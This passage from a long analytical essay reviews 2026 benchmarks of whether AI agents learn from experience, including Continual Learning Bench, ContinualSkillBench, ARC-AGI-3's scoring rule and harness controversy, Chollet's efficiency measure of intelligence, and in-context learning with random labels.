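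The ranking also depends on whether the comparison uses mean token use or the median change per task. The researchers describe OpenClaw's change as close to zero because they use the median, but its mean token use fell by 41%. These results can both be correct if OpenClaw used far fewer tokens on a few token-heavy tasks and only slightly fewer on the rest. On the second variant, mean token use was about 58% below the first attempt for Claude Code and 30% below it for GenericAgent. GenericAgent's median reduction on that variant was 55%.

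There are other reasons to be careful when comparing the agents. Eight of the paper's 12 authors also wrote the paper that introduced GenericAgent, the agent that performed best. Hermes, Claude Code and Codex had a 15-minute limit per task, which the researchers say affected success rates. Claude Code and Codex also benefited from caching, which reduces the charge for repeated text, so caching rather than a better way of doing the task may explain some of their low token use. The fall in GenericAgent's own token use is more trustworthy than its lead over the other agents.

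Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the reductions in token use lasted when three unrelated tasks came between the first attempt and the next. GenericAgent still used a median of 35.2% fewer tokens on the same task and 29.2% fewer on a variant. OpenClaw used 13.1% fewer on the same task but 22.2% more on a variant. In individual cases, they found that OpenClaw sometimes memorised answers, which greatly reduced token use on identical tasks but didn't help with new ones.

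### Many hours on one task

A system can also repeat its efforts within one long session. In *EdgeBench* (2026), from the AI research group Seed at ByteDance, an agent works on a single task for at least 12 hours and receives feedback as it goes. Some runs last more than 72 hours. This gives an agent far more time to improve than most tests do.

ByteDance Seed reports that average performance closely follows a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The fit has an R² of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. It also reports that agents' learning speed appears to double about every three months across model generations.

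Repeated guessing can produce a smooth rising curve, so such a curve alone doesn't show that an agent is learning. Suppose an agent learns nothing and has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. Its chance of having succeeded at least once is 40% after ten attempts and 87% after forty. Averaging over many tasks makes the curve smoother.

An evaluator could test whether an agent is using its experience by dividing the same 12 hours into many short sessions, each starting afresh, and keeping the best result. If one continuous session does better than this, the agent has benefited from what it carried forward. If the two do equally well, the agent has probably benefited only from having more chances to succeed.

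## Experiments with sequences of related tasks

Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues released in June 2026, consists of six sequences of related problems, including the database and radio-monitoring tasks. In each one, the agent can discover something useful that nobody tells it:

| Domain | Problems | What the agent can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 40 | The tables, columns and units of a review database |
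| Radio monitoring | 90 | The 13 channels that transmitters use |
| Sales forecasting | 12 | How fast sales of each type of furniture grow in three cities |
| Software repair | 19 | How two code libraries are laid out and tested |
| Patient survival | 20 | Which factors affect survival from a fictional disease |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three opponents |

The experts who reviewed each task judged whether early lessons would be reusable, and they also had to agree that the task was realistic and that learning would measurably raise the score. Software repair fits the benchmark's rules least well because it uses real bug reports from two public code libraries, which models may well have seen in training, and because GPT-5.4 earns about half the maximum score without any experience.

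Some of the sequences change partway through. In poker, the agent faces a player who calls every bet, an aggressive player and one who folds too often, so what it learns about one opponent can be wrong about the next. The sales forecasting tasks only appear to change. Each year the agent sees the previous year's sales from just one of three stores, sometimes with new, irrelevant columns, but the growth rates behind the data stay the same.

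### The database task

The database holds reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments in ten tables, and the three groups follow different conventions. For example, electronics has no table of product attributes, so a query that works for another group may fail there. The database also contains decoys, such as an outdated average rating that exists for only 30% of office products.

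The changes after question 20 can be hard to notice. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old price column remains. A query on the old column still returns a believable number, so the agent sees no error to suggest that its notes are out of date. The dates of musical instrument reviews move to separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old date values disappear, so an agent that keeps counting reviews by the old column will miss those reviews.

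Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, did best on this task. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 0.55 per question with its history and 0.21 without it. If all its answers were correct, 0.55 would correspond to about seven queries per question.

Experience here made the agent faster and also turned some failures into successes within the budget of 15 queries. For Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context, Asawa and colleagues found that the stateless score often dropped to zero, which happens when an answer is wrong or the agent runs out of queries, and that the stateful score did so less often. A larger budget might also have prevented some of the stateless failures.

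### Where the systems learned

One of the simplest systems, Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context, had the largest overall gain. Its normalised gain was 25.4%, meaning that experience gave it about a quarter of the improvement available to it. The table shows normalised gains for five of the 12 systems. The figures for single domains are calculated from the total scores and gains that Asawa and colleagues publish.

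| | Sonnet 4.6, plain context | Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | GPT-5.4, plain context | GPT-5.4, Mem0 | GPT-5.4, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 71% | 65% | 57% | 42% | 13% |
| Database queries | 25% | 44% | 24% | 36% | 7% |
| Radio monitoring | 24% | 35% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| Software repair | 23% | 6% | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Patient survival | 7% | −13% | −2% | −3% | 13% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −4% | −2% | 0% |
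| **Average** | 25.4% | 23.9% | 20.1% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| **Cost of a full run** | $30.40 | $38.60 | $18.40 | $18.30 | $62.80 |

Sales forecasting accounts for a large part of these averages, and without it the best system's average would be about 16%. Much of the gain in sales forecasting may come from stored data. The stateful agent keeps its files from year to year and can fit a statistical model to all the sales it has seen, while the stateless agent only ever has one year of sales from one store. This is a benefit of experience, but it requires little more than keeping the old files and using them.

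Asawa and colleagues write that their top system gained little in software repair, patient survival and poker. In their totals, the gains in patient survival and poker were indeed too small to distinguish from chance, but the 23% gain in software repair was about as large as the gain in radio monitoring.

All 12 systems had positive gains in the same three domains (sales, database queries and radio monitoring), although ACE's gain in radio monitoring was almost zero. In the other three domains, 16 of the 36 gains were negative.

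The patient survival task may be too hard for current systems. The agent has to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients from five studies, which measure different things, name their columns differently and enrol unrepresentative patients. It never finds out how accurate its estimates were. The experts thought an agent could learn the underlying pattern, but no system has clearly done so.

### Plain context against memory systems

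Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms systems built to manage memory. They tested three such systems. Mem0 extracts memories at each step and retrieves the ten most relevant ones for the next. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after every problem. The notepad system has the model keep its own structured notes. With the same model, ACE cost more than three times as much as plain context, and its gain was less than half as large.

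The conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Only GPT-5.4 was run with all of these methods. With it, Mem0 gained 20.2% (95% confidence interval ±5.9 points) and plain context gained 20.1% (±9.1 points), so either could be better. Plain context did beat the notepad with Sonnet 4.6, by 25.4% to 18.2%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad did better, by 9.4% to 6.2%, but that difference is within the margin of error.

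Mem0 and plain context reached the same average, but their gains differed by task. Mem0 gained more in database queries and software repair, where one retrieved fact, such as the location of a file, can save several steps. Plain context gained more in radio monitoring and sales. A complete radio report has to cover all 13 channels, including the silent ones, and an agent that sees only ten retrieved memories may miss some.

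The stateless baselines also affect this comparison. With its memory switched off, GPT-5.4 should do about equally well whichever memory method it normally uses. But in patient survival, where each method had a single baseline run, the baselines ranged from 0.38 points with ACE to 1.38 with the notepad, out of a possible 3.24. ACE's positive gain in that domain may reflect an unlucky baseline, since ACE's final score was lower than that of plain context. The notepad's high baseline had the opposite effect. Its normalised gain of −48% in patient survival pulled its average down to 7.8%, from 19% in the other five domains.

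Asawa and colleagues also publish scores measured against a single baseline, GPT-5.4's stateless score with plain context. By that measure, plain context scores 20.1% and Mem0 scores 15.1%, again with overlapping intervals.

By late November 2026, the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain still listed the same 12 systems, but several figures had changed. Mem0 now led plain context by 22.4% to 18.9% with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code had caught up with plain context at 24.1% with Sonnet 4.6. None of the systems used a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, so the leaderboard can't show whether the newer models that improved with practice at Epoch AI's board game would also learn more on its tasks.

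### High gain with a poor score

Gain compares a system with itself, so a system can have a high gain just because it does very badly without experience. In patient survival, an agent scores zero if its estimates are only as good as giving every group the study's overall average. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad scored −1.58 in its stateless run and −0.78 in its stateful runs, so its estimates were worse than the average even with experience. Its gain of 0.80 was the largest of the 12 systems, although its score was the lowest.

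A system can also have a high score but a small gain. In software repair, ACE had the highest score of any system, 11.6 out of 19, but GPT-5.4 scored 10.0 in ACE's stateless run. The score is more useful for choosing a system to fix software, while the gain is more useful for studying how well the system learns.

### Professional assignments with a second attempt

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tests longer and more varied work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments, or levels, in one job. In one task, the agent works for a team that uses an old processor design. It compares the design with the latest version, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fixes, checks the security of the result and writes a notice for customers.

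An agent advances to the next level only if its submission meets every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.17% of the 600 levels with one submission per level. With feedback after a failure and one chance to revise, it passed 47.67% and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks.

The median rise of 5.3 percentage points across the 17 systems combines the effects of the feedback and the extra attempt. It also includes gains on later levels that an agent could reach only because its second attempt succeeded.

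The rise is smaller than independent retries would produce. Opus 5 passed 79.2% of first levels with one submission. If a second attempt at a failed level also had a 79.2% chance of success, allowing two submissions would raise the pass rate to 95.7%, but the actual figure was 85.8%. The agent evidently tends to fail the same levels again, and the result can be explained without learning across tasks.

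Chance may also account for part of the changes, since the researchers compared one full run of each kind. The pass rate of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the OpenClaw harness was 1.3 points lower with the extra attempt. Either its results vary by at least that much between runs, or the lessons it drew from feedback did more harm than good.

In the run with one submission per level, the median system passed 50% of the second levels it reached and 75% of the fifth levels. This increase may not show learning within a task, because an agent reaches the fifth level only in tasks where it has passed the first four, and these tend to be the tasks it finds easy. An agent that never learns, but has an 80% chance of passing each level in half the tasks and a 20% chance in the other half, would pass 68% of the second levels it reaches and 80% of the fifth levels. The researchers recognise this selection effect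 and don't treat the increase as proof of learning.

With the same six models and a second attempt allowed, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2% of levels and OpenClaw passed 16.8%. This difference between harnesses does not establish how well the agents learn either, because Hermes-Agent may make better use of experience or may just be better at the tasks.

A run without accumulated knowledge would help to settle this, but *Continual Learning Exam* does not report one. For now, its results show more clearly how well agents complete long professional tasks than what they learn from earlier tasks.

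### Written skills and plain history

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does include runs without memory. It arranges 500 tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks, into sequences of 100 in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. Each sequence goes roughly from easy to hard. After every task, the agent receives feedback and can write or revise a "skill", a document of instructions to consult later.

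GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 each worked through all five sequences. They scored higher than in independent runs in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and domain, by an average of 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an agent that writes skills also keeps its history and feedback, and these could produce the gain without any skills. Guan and colleagues therefore added an in-context condition for GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7 in law, finance and healthcare:

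| Condition | What the agent keeps | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing | 0.469 |
| In-context | History and feedback | 0.585 |
| Skill-keeping | History, feedback and written skills | 0.582 |

These averages include only tasks on which the agent produced a valid answer in every condition. On average, writing down skills gave no improvement over keeping the history and feedback alone.

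On questions with one exact answer, the skill-keeping agents did better than the in-context agents in five of six comparisons and equally well in the sixth, but they did worse in five of six on open-ended questions. Guan and colleagues suggest that written procedures help an agent meet strict requirements but can make it follow earlier solutions too closely when a question is open-ended. The advantage on exact answers is small, however, as the published rates correspond to 136 correct answers out of 158 with skills and 129 without.

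Some of the gain from history may come from learning about the test rather than the subject. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex answered 9 of 28 exact-answer questions correctly in the independent condition and 24 in the in-context condition. It seems unlikely to have learned that much medicine from at most 99 earlier tasks, and may instead have learned what form the answers should take.

Two of the published skills suggest the same. Opus 4.7's skill for medical advice includes an instruction to write the output file before doing anything else, because some turns are cut short. GPT-5.3-Codex's skill for financial tables includes a warning against reporting cash alone when the graded answer combines cash and short-term investments. Giving the agent a history from another domain with the same answer formats would control for such habits.

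A larger collection of skills did not mean better learning. GPT-4o wrote 384 skills and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205, but GPT-4o used its skills less often. GPT-4.1-mini graded the skills for quality, and GPT-4o's averaged 5.7 while GPT-5.3-Codex's averaged 7.9. One of GPT-4o's skills does little more than filter trading data by date, a step that a capable model could easily write from scratch each time.

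### Successive rounds of improvement

An agent's harness can also improve between periods of work. A developer runs the agent on some tasks, has another model propose changes to the prompts or code, and keeps the changes that raise the score. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tests whether the gains from two rounds of this process add up.

One experiment applied three methods to copies of the same agent, built on GPT-5.5. It used hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. GEPA rewrote the agent's prompt, and Meta Harness edited the harness's code. RELAI-VCL could change either, but rejected any change that improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others the agent could already do.

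In the first round, each method worked with an initial set of tasks. Wang and colleagues then tested the agents on a larger set, made up of the initial tasks and some new ones. In the second round, each method worked with the larger set.

| Method | Initial set, after round 1 | Larger set, after round 1 | Larger set, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
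| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that gains add up only if the method guards against losing earlier abilities. All three work for RELAI.ai, the company behind RELAI-VCL. The experiment was small, with percentages consistent with 24 attempts on the initial set and 44 on the larger one. If those counts are right, GEPA had one fewer success than the unchanged agent. In the second round, RELAI-VCL would have gained two successes and GEPA eight, leaving GEPA two behind.

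With 44 attempts each, two scores have to differ by nearly 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. RELAI-VCL finished 20.5 points ahead of the unchanged agent, just above that threshold. The methods also differ in many ways besides the safeguard, so a direct test of the safeguard would run RELAI-VCL with and without it.

GEPA's prompt is better evidence that the method adapted too closely to its first tasks. It grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and 195 in the second. Most of the new text was lessons for individual tasks, and some of it appeared to contain details specific to those tasks. The larger set mixes the initial tasks with new ones, so a score on the new tasks alone would have measured transfer more clearly.

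### Old beliefs and new evidence

*Continual Learning Bench* and *ContinualSkillBench* both found that systems usually do better when they keep their history, and neither found a consistent further benefit from organising it into notes or skills. But no sequence in either test had more than 120 problems, so notes or skills may still help in longer sequences, when the history no longer fits in the context.

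The results conflict on whether stronger models learn more. Of the three models in *ContinualSkillBench*, Opus 4.7 had the highest average score without experience but gained the least from experience. It also gained less than Sonnet 4.6 with plain context in Continual Learning Bench. But in Epoch AI's later board game results, stronger models had begun to improve with practice and took better notes. The difference may come from the tasks, since a model that already does well on ordinary exam questions has less to learn from them than from an obscure game.

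Asawa and colleagues report that systems often cling to early false beliefs even when feedback shows that their answers are wrong. But in a transcript from the sales task, an agent gave too much weight to the latest feedback. After a forecast that scored 0.945, it decided that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, and predicted that they would stay at about 230 a year. When the next score was 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated them, and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years, although the true growth rate had not changed.

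In the patient survival tasks, another agent failed to draw on earlier studies. The 15th round's data lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent had seen such variables before, but it treated the 28 groups as not applicable and gave them all the same estimates.

No fixed rule about how far to trust old notes would prevent all these mistakes. An agent that relies on its notes will go wrong after the database changes, and one that follows the latest feedback will go wrong in sales forecasting. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had the highest score and the largest gain of any system in sales forecasting, where the growth rates stay constant. In poker, where the opponents change, it won an average of 2.6 big blinds (a standard unit of stakes) per hand without its notes and about 1.0 with them. The most likely reason is that it kept applying lessons about one opponent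 to the next.

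## Learning speed in unfamiliar environments

An agent in Continual Learning Bench can learn about one environment over as many as 120 problems. Other experiments put a system in many unfamiliar environments and measure how much experience it needs to succeed in each. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued for this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), writing that researchers should measure how efficiently a system acquires skills rather than how skilled it is.

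### Skill bought with data or built-in knowledge

Chollet objects to measuring skill because developers can "buy" it in two ways. They can write their own knowledge of a task into the program, as the builders of the chess computer Deep Blue did, or they can supply more training data. He illustrates the second way with a program that stores situations, each with a good response, and handles a new situation by using the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, but it would learn nothing that helped with a different game.

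OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play, but it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. Each task contributes roughly this much:

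skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what is built into the system before it starts the task. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test situations differ from those the system trained on. A system scores well if it becomes skilled at tasks with high generalisation difficulty, starting with few priors and seeing little data.

To make these terms exact, Chollet uses the lengths of computer programs. H(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. If y contains everything needed to work out x, H(x | y) is close to zero. Let Sol be the shortest program that performs the task to a required standard θ. Then:

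priors: P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | Sys₀)] / H(Sol)

experience: E = Σₜ [H(Sol | Sysₜ) − H(Sol | Sysₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

generalisation difficulty: G = H(Sol | Train, Sys₀) / H(Sol)

Sys₀ is the system before training, Sysₜ is the system at step t, and dataₜ is the data it receives at that step. Train is the shortest program that does as well as possible in the training situations. P is the share of the solution that the system starts with. E is the total relevant new information in the data across all steps, and G is the share of the solution that neither Sys₀ nor Train supplies.

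The full formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ_C p(C) × G / (P + E)]

Here ω is the value the evaluator places on the task, C is a course of training that brings the system up to the standard, and p(C) is the probability of that course. If the system reaches the standard only half the time, these probabilities add up to 0.5, which halves its score.

Suppose a solution is 1,000 bits long and the system starts with 200 of them, so P is 0.2. It takes in 400 bits of relevant information during training, so E is 0.4, and G is also 0.4. The ratio G / (P + E) is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. A slower learner that has to see the same information twice has an E of 0.8 and a ratio of 0.4. A system that already contains the whole solution has a G of zero, so its ratio is zero however well it performs.

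Nobody can do this calculation for a real system, because P, E and G all depend on finding the shortest program that produces a given result, and no general method can do that. An evaluator can count the steps a system takes but can't measure how much relevant new information each step contains. Priors are especially hard to measure in a language model, because its training text may include descriptions of thousands of games. Chollet says that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. The comparison should also use a fixed standard of skill, since a system that stops at a low standard will need less experience.

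*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition either. Learning speed is worth measuring whether or not it amounts to intelligence, and his argument about priors applies either way.

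### Games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which the test-taker infers a rule from about three pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. He listed several weaknesses of this test, including that it scores each answer only as right or wrong. He suggested letting test-takers interact with the task and scoring them by how much feedback they needed before they could reliably answer correctly.

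ARC-AGI-3 puts part of this idea into practice. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, released the test in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of 135 games, each displayed on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the agent can press one of a few keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, depending on the game. The prompt includes an instruction to win the game, but no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning.

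Each game has several levels. The first shows the player how the game works and is easy enough that random play occasionally solves it. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far, so a rule discovered on level two may be needed again on level five.

The designers tried to make games that don't require acquired knowledge. They used no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and assumed only knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate in people, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide. To check that two games differed enough, they tested whether a single program could solve both and be no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different from the public ones, and half of them are for testing commercial models.

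ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game once, and accepted a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, and doesn't mean that a typical person would finish them all.

### The scoring rule

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took, and uses the middle one as the human baseline (with an even number of people, the slower of the middle two). People who got stuck don't count, so the baseline for a hard level may come from just a few successful players. If h is this baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took, the paper gives the score for level l as:

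Sₗ = min(1.15, hₗ / aₗ)²

A level the agent doesn't complete scores 0. Each level has a weight equal to its number, wₗ = l. If the agent completes the first k of n levels, its score for the game is the smaller of two quantities:

min[ (w₁ + … + wₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), (w₁S₁ + … + wₙSₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) ]

The total score is the mean over all games. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × level score |
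|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.3225 | 1.3225 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

On level 1, the ratio of 10 to 8 is 1.25, which the rule caps at 1.15 before squaring. The weights add up to 15, so the first quantity is 10 / 15, or 66.7%. The last column adds up to 5.0725, so the second is 5.0725 / 15, or 33.8%. The agent's score for the game is the lower of the two, 33.8%.

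The paper is inconsistent in two places. Its text gives a maximum level score of 115%, but its formula allows 132% because it squares the ratio after capping it. With the lower maximum, the agent in the example would score 32.7%. The paper also sets n at five, although its design rules require at least six levels per game. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent on the 25 public games, counts 183 levels in them and states the rule for any number of levels.

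Squaring makes the score fall quickly. An agent that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%. ARC Prize generally stops an agent after five times the median number of human actions on a level, so a total below 1% means the agent did not finish most levels.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

ARC Prize changed the scoring rule soon after release. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original baseline was the second-best of ten players, and the maximum score per level was 1. Under that rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 was third with 0.25%. Opus 4.6 led the rescored April results with 0.50%, but all these scores are so close to zero that the order means little.

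The next models did only slightly better, if at all. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Then scores rose sharply:

| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and condensed history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.16% | – |
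| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A score of 30% could come from an agent that finishes every level with about 1.8 times the human number of actions, or from one that matches people on 30% of the games and fails the rest completely. Frontier models seem closer to the second. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected AI systems to solve games but need many more actions than people. The rise in scores therefore comes largely from models working out more games.

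After Astra's release, the makers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, reported that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it. This score is hard to compare with the official 30.16% because the test probably used the public games, as ARC Prize doesn't generally release the private ones. ARC Prize itself has published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

### What the harness keeps

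ARC Prize originally planned not to allow special harnesses on its official leaderboard, because a harness can contain its designer's solution. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with three public games. On a variant of another game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness and 0% without it, but on yet another game it scored 0% both ways. The model could evidently read the grid and send moves, and the harness supplied a strategy that suited only some games.

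OpenAI's complaint was about memory rather than strategy. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own software, which kept the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and condensed older material. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and kept only what it had written in its replies. With OpenAI's software, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

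The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a new score of 38.3%, compared with the official 7.8%. That is almost a fivefold increase, but OpenAI claims in its title that the scores tripled, so the two percentages may come from different sets of games. If they do, the 38.3% score doesn't show that Sol beats Opus 5 either.

Chollet replied that a harness built for the benchmark is not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer are fair if testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that tests with different settings for each company might not be equal. ARC Prize now publishes results from both a Standard harness, which is the same for every model, and a Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's own methods for managing context.

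The results for Astra show how much depends on this choice:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% is the best of six similar results, and the small differences between them may be due to chance. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. With no reasoning effort, there is presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit may come from keeping the conversation, including earlier moves and their results.

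TNW also notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's result came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness.

Each score measures the model and harness together, so the adapter column is more useful to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's software. The Standard column is better for comparing models, but even an identical harness can favour one of them. If the harness discards earlier reasoning, a model trained to rely on that reasoning may lose more performance than one that habitually writes everything down.

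In this comparison, which used the same model at maximum effort, keeping more of what happened earlier in a game raised the score by 36 percentage points. But Astra also carried notes forward in the Standard harness, so the difference measures the benefit of a fuller record over a partial one. Measuring the benefit of experience as a whole would require a stateless run.

### What an action count includes

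ARC Prize treats the action count as a measure of learning. It equates action efficiency with learning efficiency in its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and writes in its article on Astra that action efficiency shows how much experience with an environment a system needed. By this measure, Astra has passed the human baseline. With maximum effort in the adapter, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

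An agent can save actions in several ways that give the same score. Suppose a level takes 20 actions for a player who already understands it, and the human baseline is 50. The typical successful player then uses 30 actions on exploration and mistakes, while an agent that finishes in 25 uses only five. The agent may have chosen early moves that each revealed a lot about the game, remembered rules from earlier levels, or recognised a kind of puzzle it knew from training.

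To separate these causes, an evaluator could start one copy of the agent on level five with its history from the first four levels, and another copy with no history. If the first copy needs 25 actions and the second needs 60, experience from the earlier levels saved 35 actions. If the second needs only 27, most of the ability was there from the start or came from quick exploration within the level. ARC Prize's published scores include no such run, so they can't show how much of Astra's advantage comes from learning during the game.

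Astra's notes and programs are good evidence that it gained knowledge from play, although they don't show how many actions that knowledge saved. In one game, it recorded the coordinates of the controls that rotate or lengthen particular mechanisms, which it could hardly have known before playing. In a maze game with guards, played in another harness that let it run code, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

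For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize researchers wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning at each step. This comparison can show whether a model failed to find a rule or found it but planned badly, though its reliability depends on how accurately the coding agents read the transcripts.

The action count also leaves out thinking. An agent may consider thousands of possible moves before making one, and only that one counts. This fits Dietterich's distinction, because counting only actions limits the information an agent can collect but not the computation it can use. An agent with a low action count may therefore be far from efficient in other ways. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

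### Practice before the test

Keeping the games secret doesn't prevent a developer from training on similar ones. ARC Prize thinks this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of its test. While being tested on one of them, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained neither the name of the test nor the colour code. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, and train on the correct solutions. If the model trains on millions of these puzzles, the secret games may no longer be very new to it.

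The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after ARC-AGI-3's format was public. ARC Prize attributes the model's high ARC-AGI-3 score to stronger logical reasoning. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and was statistically tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

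A model that knows the rules before its first move didn't learn them by playing that game. Ning thinks the pattern is consistent with training on this kind of puzzle, though no one can tell from Witness what data Anthropic used. Better reasoning could also explain part of the gain, since a model may guess common rules from the first screen.

People bring prior knowledge too, and many of ARC Prize's players had probably played video games before. But nobody knows how a person's relevant knowledge compares with that of a model trained on much of the internet. By Chollet's formula, two players who need the same number of actions are equally efficient learners only if they started with equal prior knowledge. Astra's action counts therefore show that it masters these games with less new experience than people need, but not that it learns better from experience.

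Other critics question how far success on such puzzles carries over to other tasks. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objected that ARC-AGI-1 has a very specific structure, in which every task has one correct solution that follows from the simplest rule. ARC-AGI-3 replaced that format with interactive games, but ARC Prize acknowledges that these still have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

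## Examples and notes that reveal or teach an ability

A model that already knows how a type of puzzle game works has little to learn from playing one, and prior knowledge also makes a much simpler experiment hard to interpret. A user shows a language model a few film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", and then an unmarked one. The model usually marks the new review more accurately than it would have without the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning because the examples are only in the context and the model's weights stay fixed. But the model read many reviews during training, so it is unclear whether the examples taught it to judge reviews or showed it that the user wants reviews judged.

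Sometimes the examples must be revealing an ability the model already had. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) points out that a model given a few English sentences with Spanish translations will translate further sentences, although the examples don't fully specify how to translate. The model must have learned Spanish earlier. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes examples in general as a way to activate the relevant knowledge stored in the weights.

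### Random and swapped labels

Examples in a prompt can keep most of their benefit even when their labels are random. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on up to 26 sets of questions, normally with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification tasks and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. If the models were learning the task from the examples, wrong labels should have done more harm.

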